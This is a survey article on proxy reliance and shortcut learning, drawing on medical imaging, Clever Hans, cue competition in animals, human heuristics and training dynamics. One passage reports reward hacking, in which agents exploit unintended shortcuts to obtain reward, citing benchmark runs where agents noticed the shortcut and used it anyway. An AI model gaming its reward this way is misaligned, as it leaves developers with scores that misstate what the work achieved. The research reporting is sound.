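# Proxy reliance in AI models: tracking a correlate instead of the intended property

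## Tracking a proxy instead of the property

A machine learning system relies on a proxy when its output depends on something that usually accompanies the property it should judge, rather than on the property itself. In a well-known case from 2018, Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, report that the networks had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in the corner of the image. Token placement differed slightly between hospitals, and so did pneumonia rates, so the token helped predict the disease even though it carried no information about the patient's lungs.

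A model here is a program that learns its decision rules from examples instead of having them written by hand. Each example pairs an input, such as an X-ray, with a label, the answer the model should learn to give ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia"). A feature is any aspect of the input that might help to predict the label, such as a cloudy patch in the lung or the token. Researchers usually compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of right answers. A common measure for detectors that give a graded score is AUROC (often written AUC in medical papers), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

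The target property is whatever the evaluator wants the system to detect, judge or report. A proxy is anything that correlates with the target property in the data at hand but can vary independently of it. A system relies on the proxy if its output changes when the proxy changes and the target property stays fixed. Fairness researchers often use the word more narrowly. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, call an input a proxy when it tracks a protected attribute, such as race, that the model never receives. A patient's neighbourhood can be a proxy in both senses, but the metal token is a proxy only in the wider sense.

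Whether a feature is a proxy depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a review of definitions, illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. The water in the background is a distraction if the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but it is the evidence if the task is to classify them by habitat, in which case the plumage is the distraction. Relying on a proxy is not always a mistake. A person's neighbourhood, for example, can carry real information about their health, although how much weight that evidence justifies is a separate question.

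### Proxies in the input and proxies in the label

The metal token is a cue proxy, which appears in the input alongside the evidence the model should use. A proxy can also be the training target, in which case it is a label proxy. Suppose a hospital wants to find the patients with the greatest medical need but has no record of need, so it trains a model to predict the recorded cost of their care. Patients who need care but don't get it have low recorded costs, so even a model that predicts cost perfectly will rank them near the bottom. Its developers won't see the problem in the test scores, because the test labels are costs too.

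These problems need different fixes. Adding X-rays from more hospitals, or selecting a better-balanced set of the existing ones, can break the link between token and disease. Fixing bad labels requires annotating the scans again. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) mention systematic misdiagnosis of some patient groups as a possible flaw in recorded diagnoses and point out that resampling cannot correct it.

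Benchmarks have the same weakness, because their tasks and scoring rules are also proxies. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how well a test measures the property it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Of the 445 benchmark articles reviewed in the paper, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, including articles that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

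A benchmark score can track a different property from the one it is meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. A developer who picks the model with the best BBQ accuracy may therefore be selecting for reasoning ability rather than low bias.

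### Two systems with the same score

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes/no items, half of them truly "yes", a proxy agrees with the target property on 950. One system, the proxy reader, reports only the proxy. Another, the property reader, reports the property but makes a random error on 5% of items.

| Items | Number | Proxy reader: correct | Property reader: correct, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
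| Proxy and property agree | 950 | 950 | about 903 |
| Proxy and property disagree | 50 | 0 | about 47 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |

Both systems score 95% and have an AUROC of 0.95, so neither metric distinguishes them. They would still tie on a larger test with 100,000 items from the same source. The 50 items on which the property and the proxy disagree do distinguish them. A test on such items is called a separating test.

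A system that follows the proxy on a random half of the items and the noisy reading of the property on the other half also scores 95%, as does any other blend of the two. As reliance on the proxy increases, the overall score stays the same, but the score on the 50 disagreements falls from about 47 to zero.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) bases a formal measure on the same idea. The measure uses pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and match in the other, and checks whether the model's two answers agree more or less often than the two true labels do. The resulting "shortcut bias" runs from 0 to 1. In the example above, the proxy reader gets 1. The property reader gets 0.095 even though it never reads the proxy, because random errors also make its answers agree or disagree when they shouldn't. A small positive value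 is therefore weak evidence of reliance on the proxy.

The example is also simpler than real cases, where items on which the property and proxy disagree are often unusual in other ways. A cow on a beach may also be small or badly lit, and a model could miss it for that reason.

With a label proxy, the comparison reverses. If the answer key records the proxy by mistake, the proxy reader scores 100% and the property reader scores about 90.5%. The property reader matches the proxy on roughly 905 items, made up of the 903 where it is right and the proxy agrees with the property, plus two or three where its error matches the proxy. Even a flawless reader of the property would get only 95%. A developer who chose by score would choose the system that ignores the property, and could learn this from the 50 separating items only by measuring the property independently.

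### Correlated, decodable, used

As the figure of 905 shows, the property reader's output correlates strongly with the proxy, yet does not depend on it at all. Such a correlation is therefore not enough to show that a system relies on the proxy, since a good system's output should correlate with the proxy whenever the proxy correlates with the property.

A subtler mistake, and an easy one to make, is to conclude that a model uses a property because the property can be decoded from its activations. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes from its input before it produces an answer. To test whether a property can be decoded, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the property from the activations. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the property.

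Glocker and colleagues tested this step on chest X-rays. They froze a network that detects disease and trained a new final layer to predict patients' self-reported race, which it did with an AUROC of about 0.78. An earlier study had treated similar results as a sign that diagnostic models risk using race. But Glocker and colleagues got almost the same figure, 0.77 to 0.79, from a network trained on ordinary photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 from a network with random weights. Neither network had been trained to diagnose disease, so neither could have learned to use race for diagnosis. They conclude that decodability is necessary for use but not sufficient.

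Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, found the same gap with age. They trained models to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on two versions of a dataset: one in which patients with and without the condition had similar ages, and one in which age and diagnosis were correlated. They then compared models from which a probe could decode age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so the probe could not distinguish models trained on one version from those trained on the other. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patient age in the models trained on the balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on the skewed data.

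A successful probe is not always necessary for a model to be using the information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts shapes. They copied the activations at a shape's location from one image's run into another's and checked whether the model's count changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from those locations with over 90% accuracy, but swapping the activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but the swap flipped the answer. These results are compatible with those of Glocker and colleagues, who probed the last stage before the output, where a simple final layer must be able to read any information it uses. In earlier layers, a failed probe is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

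Showing that a model depends on a piece of information therefore requires an intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that a network represents from information that its later computations use, and recommend removing or changing the information to see whether the output moves as expected. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They split its activations into thousands of components and ranked them first by alignment with a truth probe, then by how sensitive the model's true/false answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 entries. Deleting components that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements. Deleting the same number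 of components that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped it on 6%, and deleting random ones flipped it on 1%. The experiment covers one model on one narrow task, but it illustrates how a probe can be accurate about a model while reading mostly from components that hardly affect its output.

The evidence about the metal token also calls for caution. Bell and Wang describe a heatmap, which shows the image regions that appear to matter to the network. Hu and colleagues warn that heatmaps can look convincing even when they are only weakly tied to the computation. Erasing the token and running the image again would be a more direct test.

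### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and Clever Hans

Most of the research on cue proxies uses older names, and the names overlap. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, describe a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, and list "spurious correlation", "Clever Hans effect" and several kinds of "bias" as other terms for shortcut learning. *Navigating Shortcuts* makes a more useful distinction: a spurious correlation is a fact about the data, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on one. Clever Hans behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended body language, means using a shortcut. The review recommends reserving "confounder" for its causal meaning, a common cause of two correlated things.

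Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, organize the field around spurious correlation instead. Shortcut learning means exploiting such correlations when they are easy to learn. Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first, helps explain why this happens, and work on group robustness addresses the harm to minority groups for whom the correlation fails. These accounts are mostly compatible, but they disagree about how to define a spurious attribute. Ye and colleagues define it as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects to an earlier form of this definition because a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious, as when every waterbird photograph in a dataset, and no landbird photograph, carries a photographer's signature. The objection seems right, since training would not lead a model to rely on a proxy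 that predicted nothing in the training data.

Statisticians use "spurious" differently, to describe a correlation in which neither thing causes the other. By that standard, the link between the tides and the brightness of the night is spurious because the moon affects both, but Bell and Wang note that one could predict the tide from the light fairly well. In their survey of the literature, they found that machine-learning researchers rarely apply the causal definition. Researchers instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, holds on new data, is one a person would use, or does harm. The metal token is spurious by all four criteria, which is perhaps why it is such a popular example, but the background in a bird photograph is harder to classify.

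Li and colleagues observe that the field still lacks an agreed formal definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. With the core part held fixed, the spurious part still carries information about the target during training, but carries none once the model is in use. This definition fits the X-rays if the lungs alone leave some doubt about the diagnosis. It fits a clear photograph of a cow badly, because the animal is enough to determine the label and the grass adds no information, although a network may still rely on the grass if it is easier to extract. The definition of Li and colleagues is too broad. They prove that, wherever a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between zero and one has some shortcut feature, which would seem to include a model whose mistakes are pure noise.

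For testing, a shortcut is best understood as a decision rule that uses a cue proxy, works on the usual test data, and fails when the cue stops correlating with the intended property. Proxy reliance is a broader idea that also covers label proxies, and reliance on a cue that happens never to fail or that the evidence supports.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The agent may recognise the gap between the score and the task's purpose. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and a grading model found that agents had named the shortcut or questioned their method's validity in 404 of 681 reward-hacking runs. Proxy reliance does not require such recognition. A diagnostic network that responds to a metal token, for example, has no representation of a rule that it is breaking.

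### Three ways of testing

A partial-input test removes the part of the input that the task should require, for example by blacking out the lungs in a chest image, and checks whether accuracy stays high. If it does, something else in the image is enough to produce the right answers. This is stronger evidence of a flaw in the dataset than in the model, which might still use the lungs when they are visible.

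An evaluator can also build a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one attribute. Wu and Xiao showed language models two simulated patients and asked which should have priority. They then switched one patient's proxy fields to the values that patient would have had in another demographic group, held the clinical fields fixed, and measured the change in the probability that the model chose that patient. This method comes closest to the definition of proxy reliance, and it measures how strong the reliance is as well as whether it exists. Outside simulations, it is hard to change only one attribute. Evaluators also need some knowledge of the field to guess which changes should be harmless. In music recognition, for example, researchers have tried slight equalisation and cropping irrelevant passages.

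Finally, an evaluator can test the model on items where the property and the proxy disagree, such as images of landbirds over water or cows on sand. Ordinary data contain few such items (50 in 1,000 in the example above), so evaluators usually have to search for them or build them. When the label itself is the proxy, they also need a measurement of the property that does not come from the label, such as an independent assessment of how ill the low-cost patients are.

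## The same error in animals and people

Psychologists studied proxy reliance in animals long before researchers studied it in AI models. The "Clever Hans effect" is named after a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin who spent four years teaching it arithmetic, reading and the calendar. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot, and by 1904 it could answer other people's questions even when von Osten was away. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) reports how he and the psychologist Carl Stumpf worked out what the horse was doing.

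In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, the zoo director and Stumpf, spent two days looking for tricks. Different members watched different parts of von Osten's body. They saw no signal and said so publicly, and many people concluded that Hans could think. But the group had asked only whether von Osten was helping the horse, and had ruled out only deliberate signals and the unintentional ones that trainers already knew about. In some trials, Hans tapped numbers that von Osten, the questioner, hadn't been told. Other people in the courtyard may have been thinking of those numbers, and Pfungst suspected that the horse was responding to one of these people.

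Pfungst therefore ran trials in which nobody present knew the answer. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated each problem with both numbers known. Because the two kinds of trial alternated, a tired or unwilling horse should have done badly on both.

| Test | Cue unavailable: correct | Cue available: correct |
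|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals (does the questioner know the answer?) | 4 of 49 | 41 of 42 |
| Finding a written word (same) | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Addition (same) | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Large blinders (can Hans see the questioner?) | 2 of 35 | 50 of 56 |

The first three rows show that Hans wasn't reading or doing arithmetic, because a horse that could do either wouldn't need a questioner who knew the answer. They also show how strict the control had to be. In a calendar test, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right, and his keeper, who was standing nearby, turned out to know the day of the week for those four.

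The blinders tested whether Hans got his information by sight. He wore them in both conditions while the questioner stepped in or out of view, so discomfort couldn't explain the failures. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had looked round the edge. Hans got 72% of those right. Counting them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have raised the score for unseen questioners from 24% to about 53% and made it look as though Hans didn't need to see the questioner. Hearing was easier to rule out, since Hans answered correctly even when the questioner stayed silent.

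Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned slightly forward to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Since the questioner might have been reacting to the horse, observers with stopwatches checked which moved first. The head usually moved first for Pfungst and another regular questioner. The timings were less clear for von Osten, whose movements were harder to see.

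Pfungst then varied his posture independently of the correct answer. He asked for 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but didn't move until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results. These trials showed that Hans was relying on a proxy, since his response followed the questioner's posture rather than the correct answer. The cue also explained behaviour that admirers had read as signs of thought. Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number because von Osten leaned further forward for large numbers. If the signal to stop came slightly late, the horse would pull its foot back in mid-tap, as if it had noticed its own mistake.

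Von Osten and his circle might still have been the only people who made these movements, or he might have deliberately trained the horse to follow them. In the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's place. Twenty-five people, who didn't know the purpose of the experiment, concentrated on a number or a simple sum while he tapped with his right hand and stopped when he thought he saw the signal. All but two made the movement, which was usually smaller than a millimetre, and nobody worked out what he was watching for. With the more suitable subjects, he could tell whether they were adding 3 and 2 or 2 and 3. This shows that von Osten could have signalled to the horse without meaning to, though it doesn't prove that he never did so on purpose.

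Pfungst hadn't seen the original lessons, so he reconstructed how Hans learned the cue. In his account, the horse saw varying numbers of wooden pins and heard words that meant nothing to it. Only von Osten's movement at the final tap stayed the same, and Hans got bread or a carrot for stopping at that moment. As Hans improved, von Osten became less tense and his movements shrank, until even practised observers missed them.

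### Cue competition

Pfungst found no sign that Hans could have learned arithmetic instead. A network reading chest X-rays, however, could learn from the lungs as well as from the metal token. Research on how animals learn when several signals predict the same outcome is therefore a better guide to the network than Hans is. Psychologists use the term cue competition for the general effect in which learning about one signal reduces learning about another.

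In overshadowing, an animal is trained with two signals together and learns mostly about the stronger one. Ivan Pavlov found in the 1920s that a weak stimulus trained alongside a strong one could produce little or no response by itself, even though dogs learned it well when it was the only signal. Blocking depends on what the animal has already learned. Leon Kamin demonstrated it in the late 1960s with rats that pressed a lever for food. A rat that expects a shock presses less, so Kamin measured what it had learned about a signal by comparing presses during the signal with presses just before. On his scale, 0.5 means the signal has no effect and 0 means the rat stops pressing.

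Kamin first taught one group of rats that a noise meant a shock, then gave them eight trials in which the noise and a light came on together before the shock. A second group had only the eight combined trials. When Kamin tested the light alone, the first group scored 0.45 and the second scored 0.05, with lower scores indicating that the rats had learned more about the light. Both groups had seen the light followed by a shock equally often, but the rats that already had a reliable signal in the noise had learned almost nothing about the light.

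Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a simple rule in 1972 that produces both effects:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate for that cue × (actual outcome − outcome predicted by all the cues present)

Suppose the shock has a value of 1. In blocking, the noise alone predicts 1 after training, so when the light is added the difference in brackets is zero and the light gains no strength. For overshadowing, suppose that both cues start at zero, with learning rates of 0.4 for the strong cue and 0.1 for the weak one. The difference in brackets is the same for both on every trial, so their strengths stay in a ratio of four to one, and learning stops when they reach 0.8 and 0.2. The weak cue would have reached 1 on its own. Both cues predict the outcome perfectly, so the rule favours the strong cue only because it is learned faster.

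Engineers use essentially the same rule, called the "delta rule", to train simple one-layer networks, so the comparison between rats and these networks is fairly exact. Deep networks are more complicated and need their own experiments on cue choice. How general blocking is in animals is also uncertain. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments with rodents that failed to find it, despite using procedures very close to the classic ones. They didn't conclude that blocking is unreal, but nobody can yet say precisely when it will occur.

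If something like blocking happens in a trained model, adding more good evidence may not fix the model's reliance on a proxy. A model that already gets the right answer from the proxy has little error left to learn from, so the new examples need to be ones where the proxy gives the wrong answer.

### Attribute substitution

People also judge one thing by another, often without any training on the task. In 2002 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed a general account of this, called attribute substitution. In the online text of his 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2018) explains that a person who has to assess a target attribute may instead assess a related heuristic attribute that comes to mind more readily. For example, someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year may answer according to how easily they can recall quick break-ups. In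 the terms used for AI models, the target attribute is the target property and the heuristic attribute is a proxy.

The theory depends on accessibility, meaning how easily a thought comes to mind. In one study that Kahneman describes, researchers asked college students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first. Presumably, the dating question brought dating to mind, and students then used it as a convenient measure of their happiness.

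To test for substitution more directly, researchers ask separate groups to judge the target attribute and the suspected substitute, then compare the answers. If the same people made both judgments, the first might influence the second or reveal the experiment's purpose. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, used this design with a fictional graduate student, Tom W. A short sketch described him as intelligent, orderly, uncreative, fond of corny puns and not much interested in other people. One group of 114 psychology graduate students ranked nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. A second group of 69 ranked the fields by how similar he was to a typical student in each, and a third group of 65, who didn't see the sketch, estimated the share of all graduate students in each field.

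The average likelihood rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the average similarity rankings and −0.65 with the estimated size of the fields. More than 95% of the first group thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education, although the third group estimated that 20% of students were in humanities and education and 7% were in computer science.

Similarity is reasonable to consider here, so the correlation of 0.97 doesn't by itself show a mistake. If the sketch were more than three times as likely to fit a computer science student as a humanities student, participants would be right to rank computer science higher. Kahneman and Tversky answer that the participants had little faith in the psychological tests behind the sketch. The participants' median estimate was that such tests would predict the right field 23% of the time.

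A second experiment provides better evidence. Participants saw sketches of five other students. One group learned that people's predictions from such sketches were right about 55% of the time, and the other group learned that they were right about 27% of the time. People should give more weight to the size of each field when the sketches are less accurate. The 27% group was less confident, but its rankings correlated only slightly more with field size, at 0.16 on average against 0.13 in the other group. When participants then ranked the fields for a student about whom they knew nothing, the correlation rose to 0.74. They knew roughly how large the fields were, and used that knowledge when they had no personality sketch.

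Kahneman thinks the participants understood the question about likelihood but didn't notice that they were answering a different one, about similarity. The answer about similarity comes to mind easily and feels right, much as a familiar question can make people feel they know its answer. He finds it implausible that the participants simply took "likely" to mean "similar", because that would require educated people to have a concept of probability that coincides with similarity.

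### Are simple cues a mistake?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that this research makes people look more irrational than they are. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) criticises the heuristics-and-biases programme, which Kahneman and Tversky started, for treating logical rules such as Bayesian updating as a universal standard for individual decisions. He and his colleagues have also shown that simple rules can be very accurate.

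One of these rules is called "take the best". To guess which of two cities is larger, a person first checks the most reliable cue, such as whether one of them is a national capital. If that cue separates the cities, the person answers without checking the others; otherwise they try the next cue. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, which weighs all the cues together, on 20 sets of real data. Regression was slightly more accurate on the data used to fit it (77% against 75%), but take the best was more accurate on new data (71% against 68%) and used an average of 2.4 cues instead of 7.7. This is probably because regression estimates more quantities from a small sample, and so picks up more of its noise.

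Kahneman and Tversky's 1974 review called heuristics "quite useful" in general, though sometimes the cause of severe errors. Kahneman later wrote little about Gigerenzer's alternative, and Collins, in *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*, found only one substantive comment on it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in an endnote. There Kahneman grants that simple rules can do well, but says there is little evidence that people use them. He also doubts that the mind needs to ignore information to be fast, since the brain processes so much of it in parallel.

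The two sides' accuracy results partly measure different things. Czerlinski and colleagues counted right answers on ordinary cases, where a good cue usually agrees with the truth. Kahneman and Tversky used a separating test, built from cases in which the cue and the truth should differ. A person could do very well on the first test and badly on the second.

Gigerenzer questioned more directly whether the errors are real. He argued that they disappear when researchers ask about frequencies ("how many out of 100?") instead of the probability of a single event, and when participants can see that the cases are a random sample. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that they had already shown that frequencies can greatly reduce one kind of error, but that others remain. They cite an experiment in which people practised diagnosing two diseases over 250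 trials, with feedback. One disease was three times as common as the other, yet when participants later estimated how often each symptom meant the rare disease, they answered as if the two were equally common. Kahneman and Tversky conclude from the wider evidence that people generally give stated base rates too little weight but don't ignore them, which is a more moderate claim than the Tom W. result might suggest.

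Later work supports the existence of the errors more clearly than the explanation for them. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Leung, Wong and colleagues repeated a version of this study with 1,032 people, using a design that Kahneman and one of his critics had developed together, and the Linda results supported the effect. But *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* found that people made the same kind of error about drawing marbles from boxes while paying attention to how common each marble was. This suggests that judging by similarity wasn't the cause, so an error that fits a suspected proxy can have another source.

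### How far the comparisons go

Like a neural network, Hans was rewarded for his answers regardless of how he produced them, so using a proxy could bring as much reward as using the intended method.

Hans's cue was unusual, however, because it came from the questioner and could be right almost every time if the questioner knew the answer. A hospital's metal token only indicates that pneumonia is somewhat more or less likely. Hans is more like a model trained on a dataset in which the answer has leaked into the input, for example through a file name. Training also changed Hans's cue, since von Osten moved less as Hans improved, whereas a fixed collection of X-rays does not change as the network improves.

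The comparison with human judgment is looser. Nobody had rewarded Kahneman and Tversky's participants for predicting careers from personality sketches, and the theory explains their answers by what came easily to mind at that moment. A network may instead favour a proxy because the proxy was easy to extract during training. An ordinary image classifier also saves no effort by using a shortcut on a hard image, because it does the same amount of computation for every image. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering are closer to the human case, because the amount of computation they do can vary.

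Unlike Hans, participants in the Tom W. study had the knowledge they needed. Kahneman cites research in which people used base rates more when told to think like statisticians, but no instruction could have helped Hans to add. When a language model relies on a proxy, a reminder of the relevant evidence may be worth trying. If the reminder fixes the problem, the model could already use that evidence. If it doesn't, the model may lack the ability or may not have responded to that particular reminder.

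### Lessons from comparative psychology

Researchers who study animal minds have had to guard against both crediting an animal with an ability it lacks, as with Hans, and missing an ability because the test is badly suited to the animal. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) recommend that AI researchers guard against the same two mistakes when they test AI systems.

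Researchers later repeated the first mistake with elephants. Samhita and Gross (2013), in *The "Clever Hans Phenomenon" revisited*, describe studies that seemed to show that elephants, unlike any other animal, don't find it harder to tell two quantities apart when the ratio between them is close to one. When other researchers repeated the work so that neither the experimenter nor the elephant's keeper knew where the food was or how much there was, the elephants showed the usual difficulty. Samhita and Gross want researchers to avoid all face-to-face contact with animals during tests. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to keep any hint of the expected answer out of the prompt.

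Voudouris and colleagues use dogs as an example of the second mistake. In early experiments, researchers hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen and left the reward there. Dogs often failed to find it, and the researchers concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the moving container had distracted them, and other tests suggest that they can track hidden objects. Voudouris and colleagues compare this with language models' poor results on sums with large numbers. Models read text in chunks that can split a long number awkwardly, and their arithmetic improved greatly when researchers reduced that problem.

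In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for this second mistake, which is taking a failure as proof that an ability is missing when something else in the task got in the way. They discuss a study in which people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

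Separating tests can have the same problem. Models did well at continuing patterns of letters, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version also required counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models of the time did badly. Since both explanations predict a lower score, testing the counting separately, or giving the models a tool for it, would help distinguish them.

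Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model which succeeds by a non-human method isn't really competent. Competence depends on how widely the method works. In their example, a model that had learned a general procedure for addition would be competent even if no human adds that way, but one that had memorised a huge table of sums would not, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

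This standard makes some supposed tricks harder to judge. Voudouris and colleagues give image recognition as a modern Clever Hans case. Changes too small for people to see can make a network misidentify an object, and they attribute this to the network's reliance on superficial textures and patterns. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 paper they cite, argued that some of these invisible patterns help predict what is in ordinary photographs. The network's answer changes when someone alters the pattern but not the object, and that is a better reason to call the pattern a trick than the fact that people can't see it. Hans also fails by this standard, and would fail even if people used the same cue to do arithmetic.

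## Why training settles on the easier cue

The delta rule, which describes both animal learning and simple one-layer networks, explains how a quickly learned cue can limit how much is learned about a slower one when both are always right. It doesn't explain why a network would keep relying on a cue that is sometimes wrong. If the quickly learned cue fails on some trials and the slower one never does, the rule keeps correcting the resulting errors, and eventually the slower cue has all the strength. Yet deep networks often end up using the poorer of two predictors, even though both are in the input.

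### How a poorer predictor gets ahead

Most networks learn by gradient descent. The training program measures the average error on a batch of examples, works out how a tiny change in each weight (an adjustable number in the network) would alter that error, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Each step depends only on what would reduce the error from where the network is now, so the procedure never compares whole strategies, such as reading the lungs and reading the metal token, to see which would do better in the end.

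Suppose the intended property gives the right label on all 100 training examples, and a proxy gives it on 95. With the usual error measure for classification, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. An untrained network gives each of the two labels a probability of about 0.5, so every example pulls with a strength of about 0.5. All 100 pull toward using the property, for a total of about 50. For the proxy, 95 pull toward it and 5 pull away, for a net total of about 45.

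Training pulls the network slightly more strongly towards the property than towards the proxy, but equal pulls can have very different effects. Changing one weight may be enough for the network to use a large patch of colour, while several layers of weights may have to change together before it can detect a faint shape. If the network learns the proxy much faster, it soon gives about 95% probability to whichever label the proxy indicates, and the pulls towards the two cues then change.

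| Total pull toward using | Untrained network | Network that has learned the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy | 45 | 0 |
| The property | 50 | 9.5 |

The 95 ordinary examples now pull with a force of 0.05 each and the 5 exceptions with 0.95 each, so each group pulls with a total force of 4.75. These forces cancel for the proxy, so its influence stops changing, while for the property they add up to less than a fifth of the original pull. If the proxy failed on only 1 example in 1,000, the pull toward the property would drop to 0.4% of its starting value. The network could still improve by learning the property, but a developer watching the average error might well stop training before it does.

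Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the early part of this process. If α is the share of ordinary examples, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the proxy and the property, the network learns the proxy faster at first when

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

With 95 ordinary examples in 100, the bracket equals 0.9, so the proxy needs to be only about 11% stronger than the property. With 60 in 100, it must be five times as strong. The proof uses an approximation suited to very wide networks and does not establish what makes a feature strong. Fazla and Hashemi also trained an image network on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds over water. For landbirds on land, they measured the network's response to the bird alone and to the background alone at intervals during training.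 The response to the background settled much sooner.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied what makes one feature easier to learn than another. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input and use it. Availability covers anything that makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity would justify.

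They built datasets in which they could set a feature's predictivity and availability independently. Each example starts as two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature, which both tend to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The core feature's sign matches the label 90% of the time, a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut's predictivity lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The researchers multiply each number by an amplification factor, then by that feature's own random direction (a list of 100 numbers), and add the two resulting lists together. Amplifying the shortcut makes it more available without making it more predictive of the label.

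Even an ideal classifier may use the shortcut to some extent, because two noisy cues can be better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. They use 900 test points that cover the combinations of the two features, and check how closely the decisions follow each feature:

reliance = alignment with the shortcut − alignment with the core feature

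shortcut bias = network's reliance − optimal classifier's reliance

The scale runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the network gives the shortcut as much weight as it should. (The "shortcut bias" of Li and colleagues is a different measure, with no optimal classifier in it.)

When the core feature and the shortcut both had a predictivity of 0.9, networks favoured whichever was more amplified. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was the poorer predictor. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias towards it grew as the researchers added layers.

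Nonlinearity also affected the bias. A modern network applies an activation function between its layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Without such functions, any stack of layers amounts to a single weighted sum. When the cues were equally predictive and the amplification ratio was 32, networks with ReLU or tanh, another common activation function, had a larger bias than a linear network of the same size. Linear models were generally relatively unbiased, which fits the delta rule's prediction that a linear learner will eventually drop the poorer cue.

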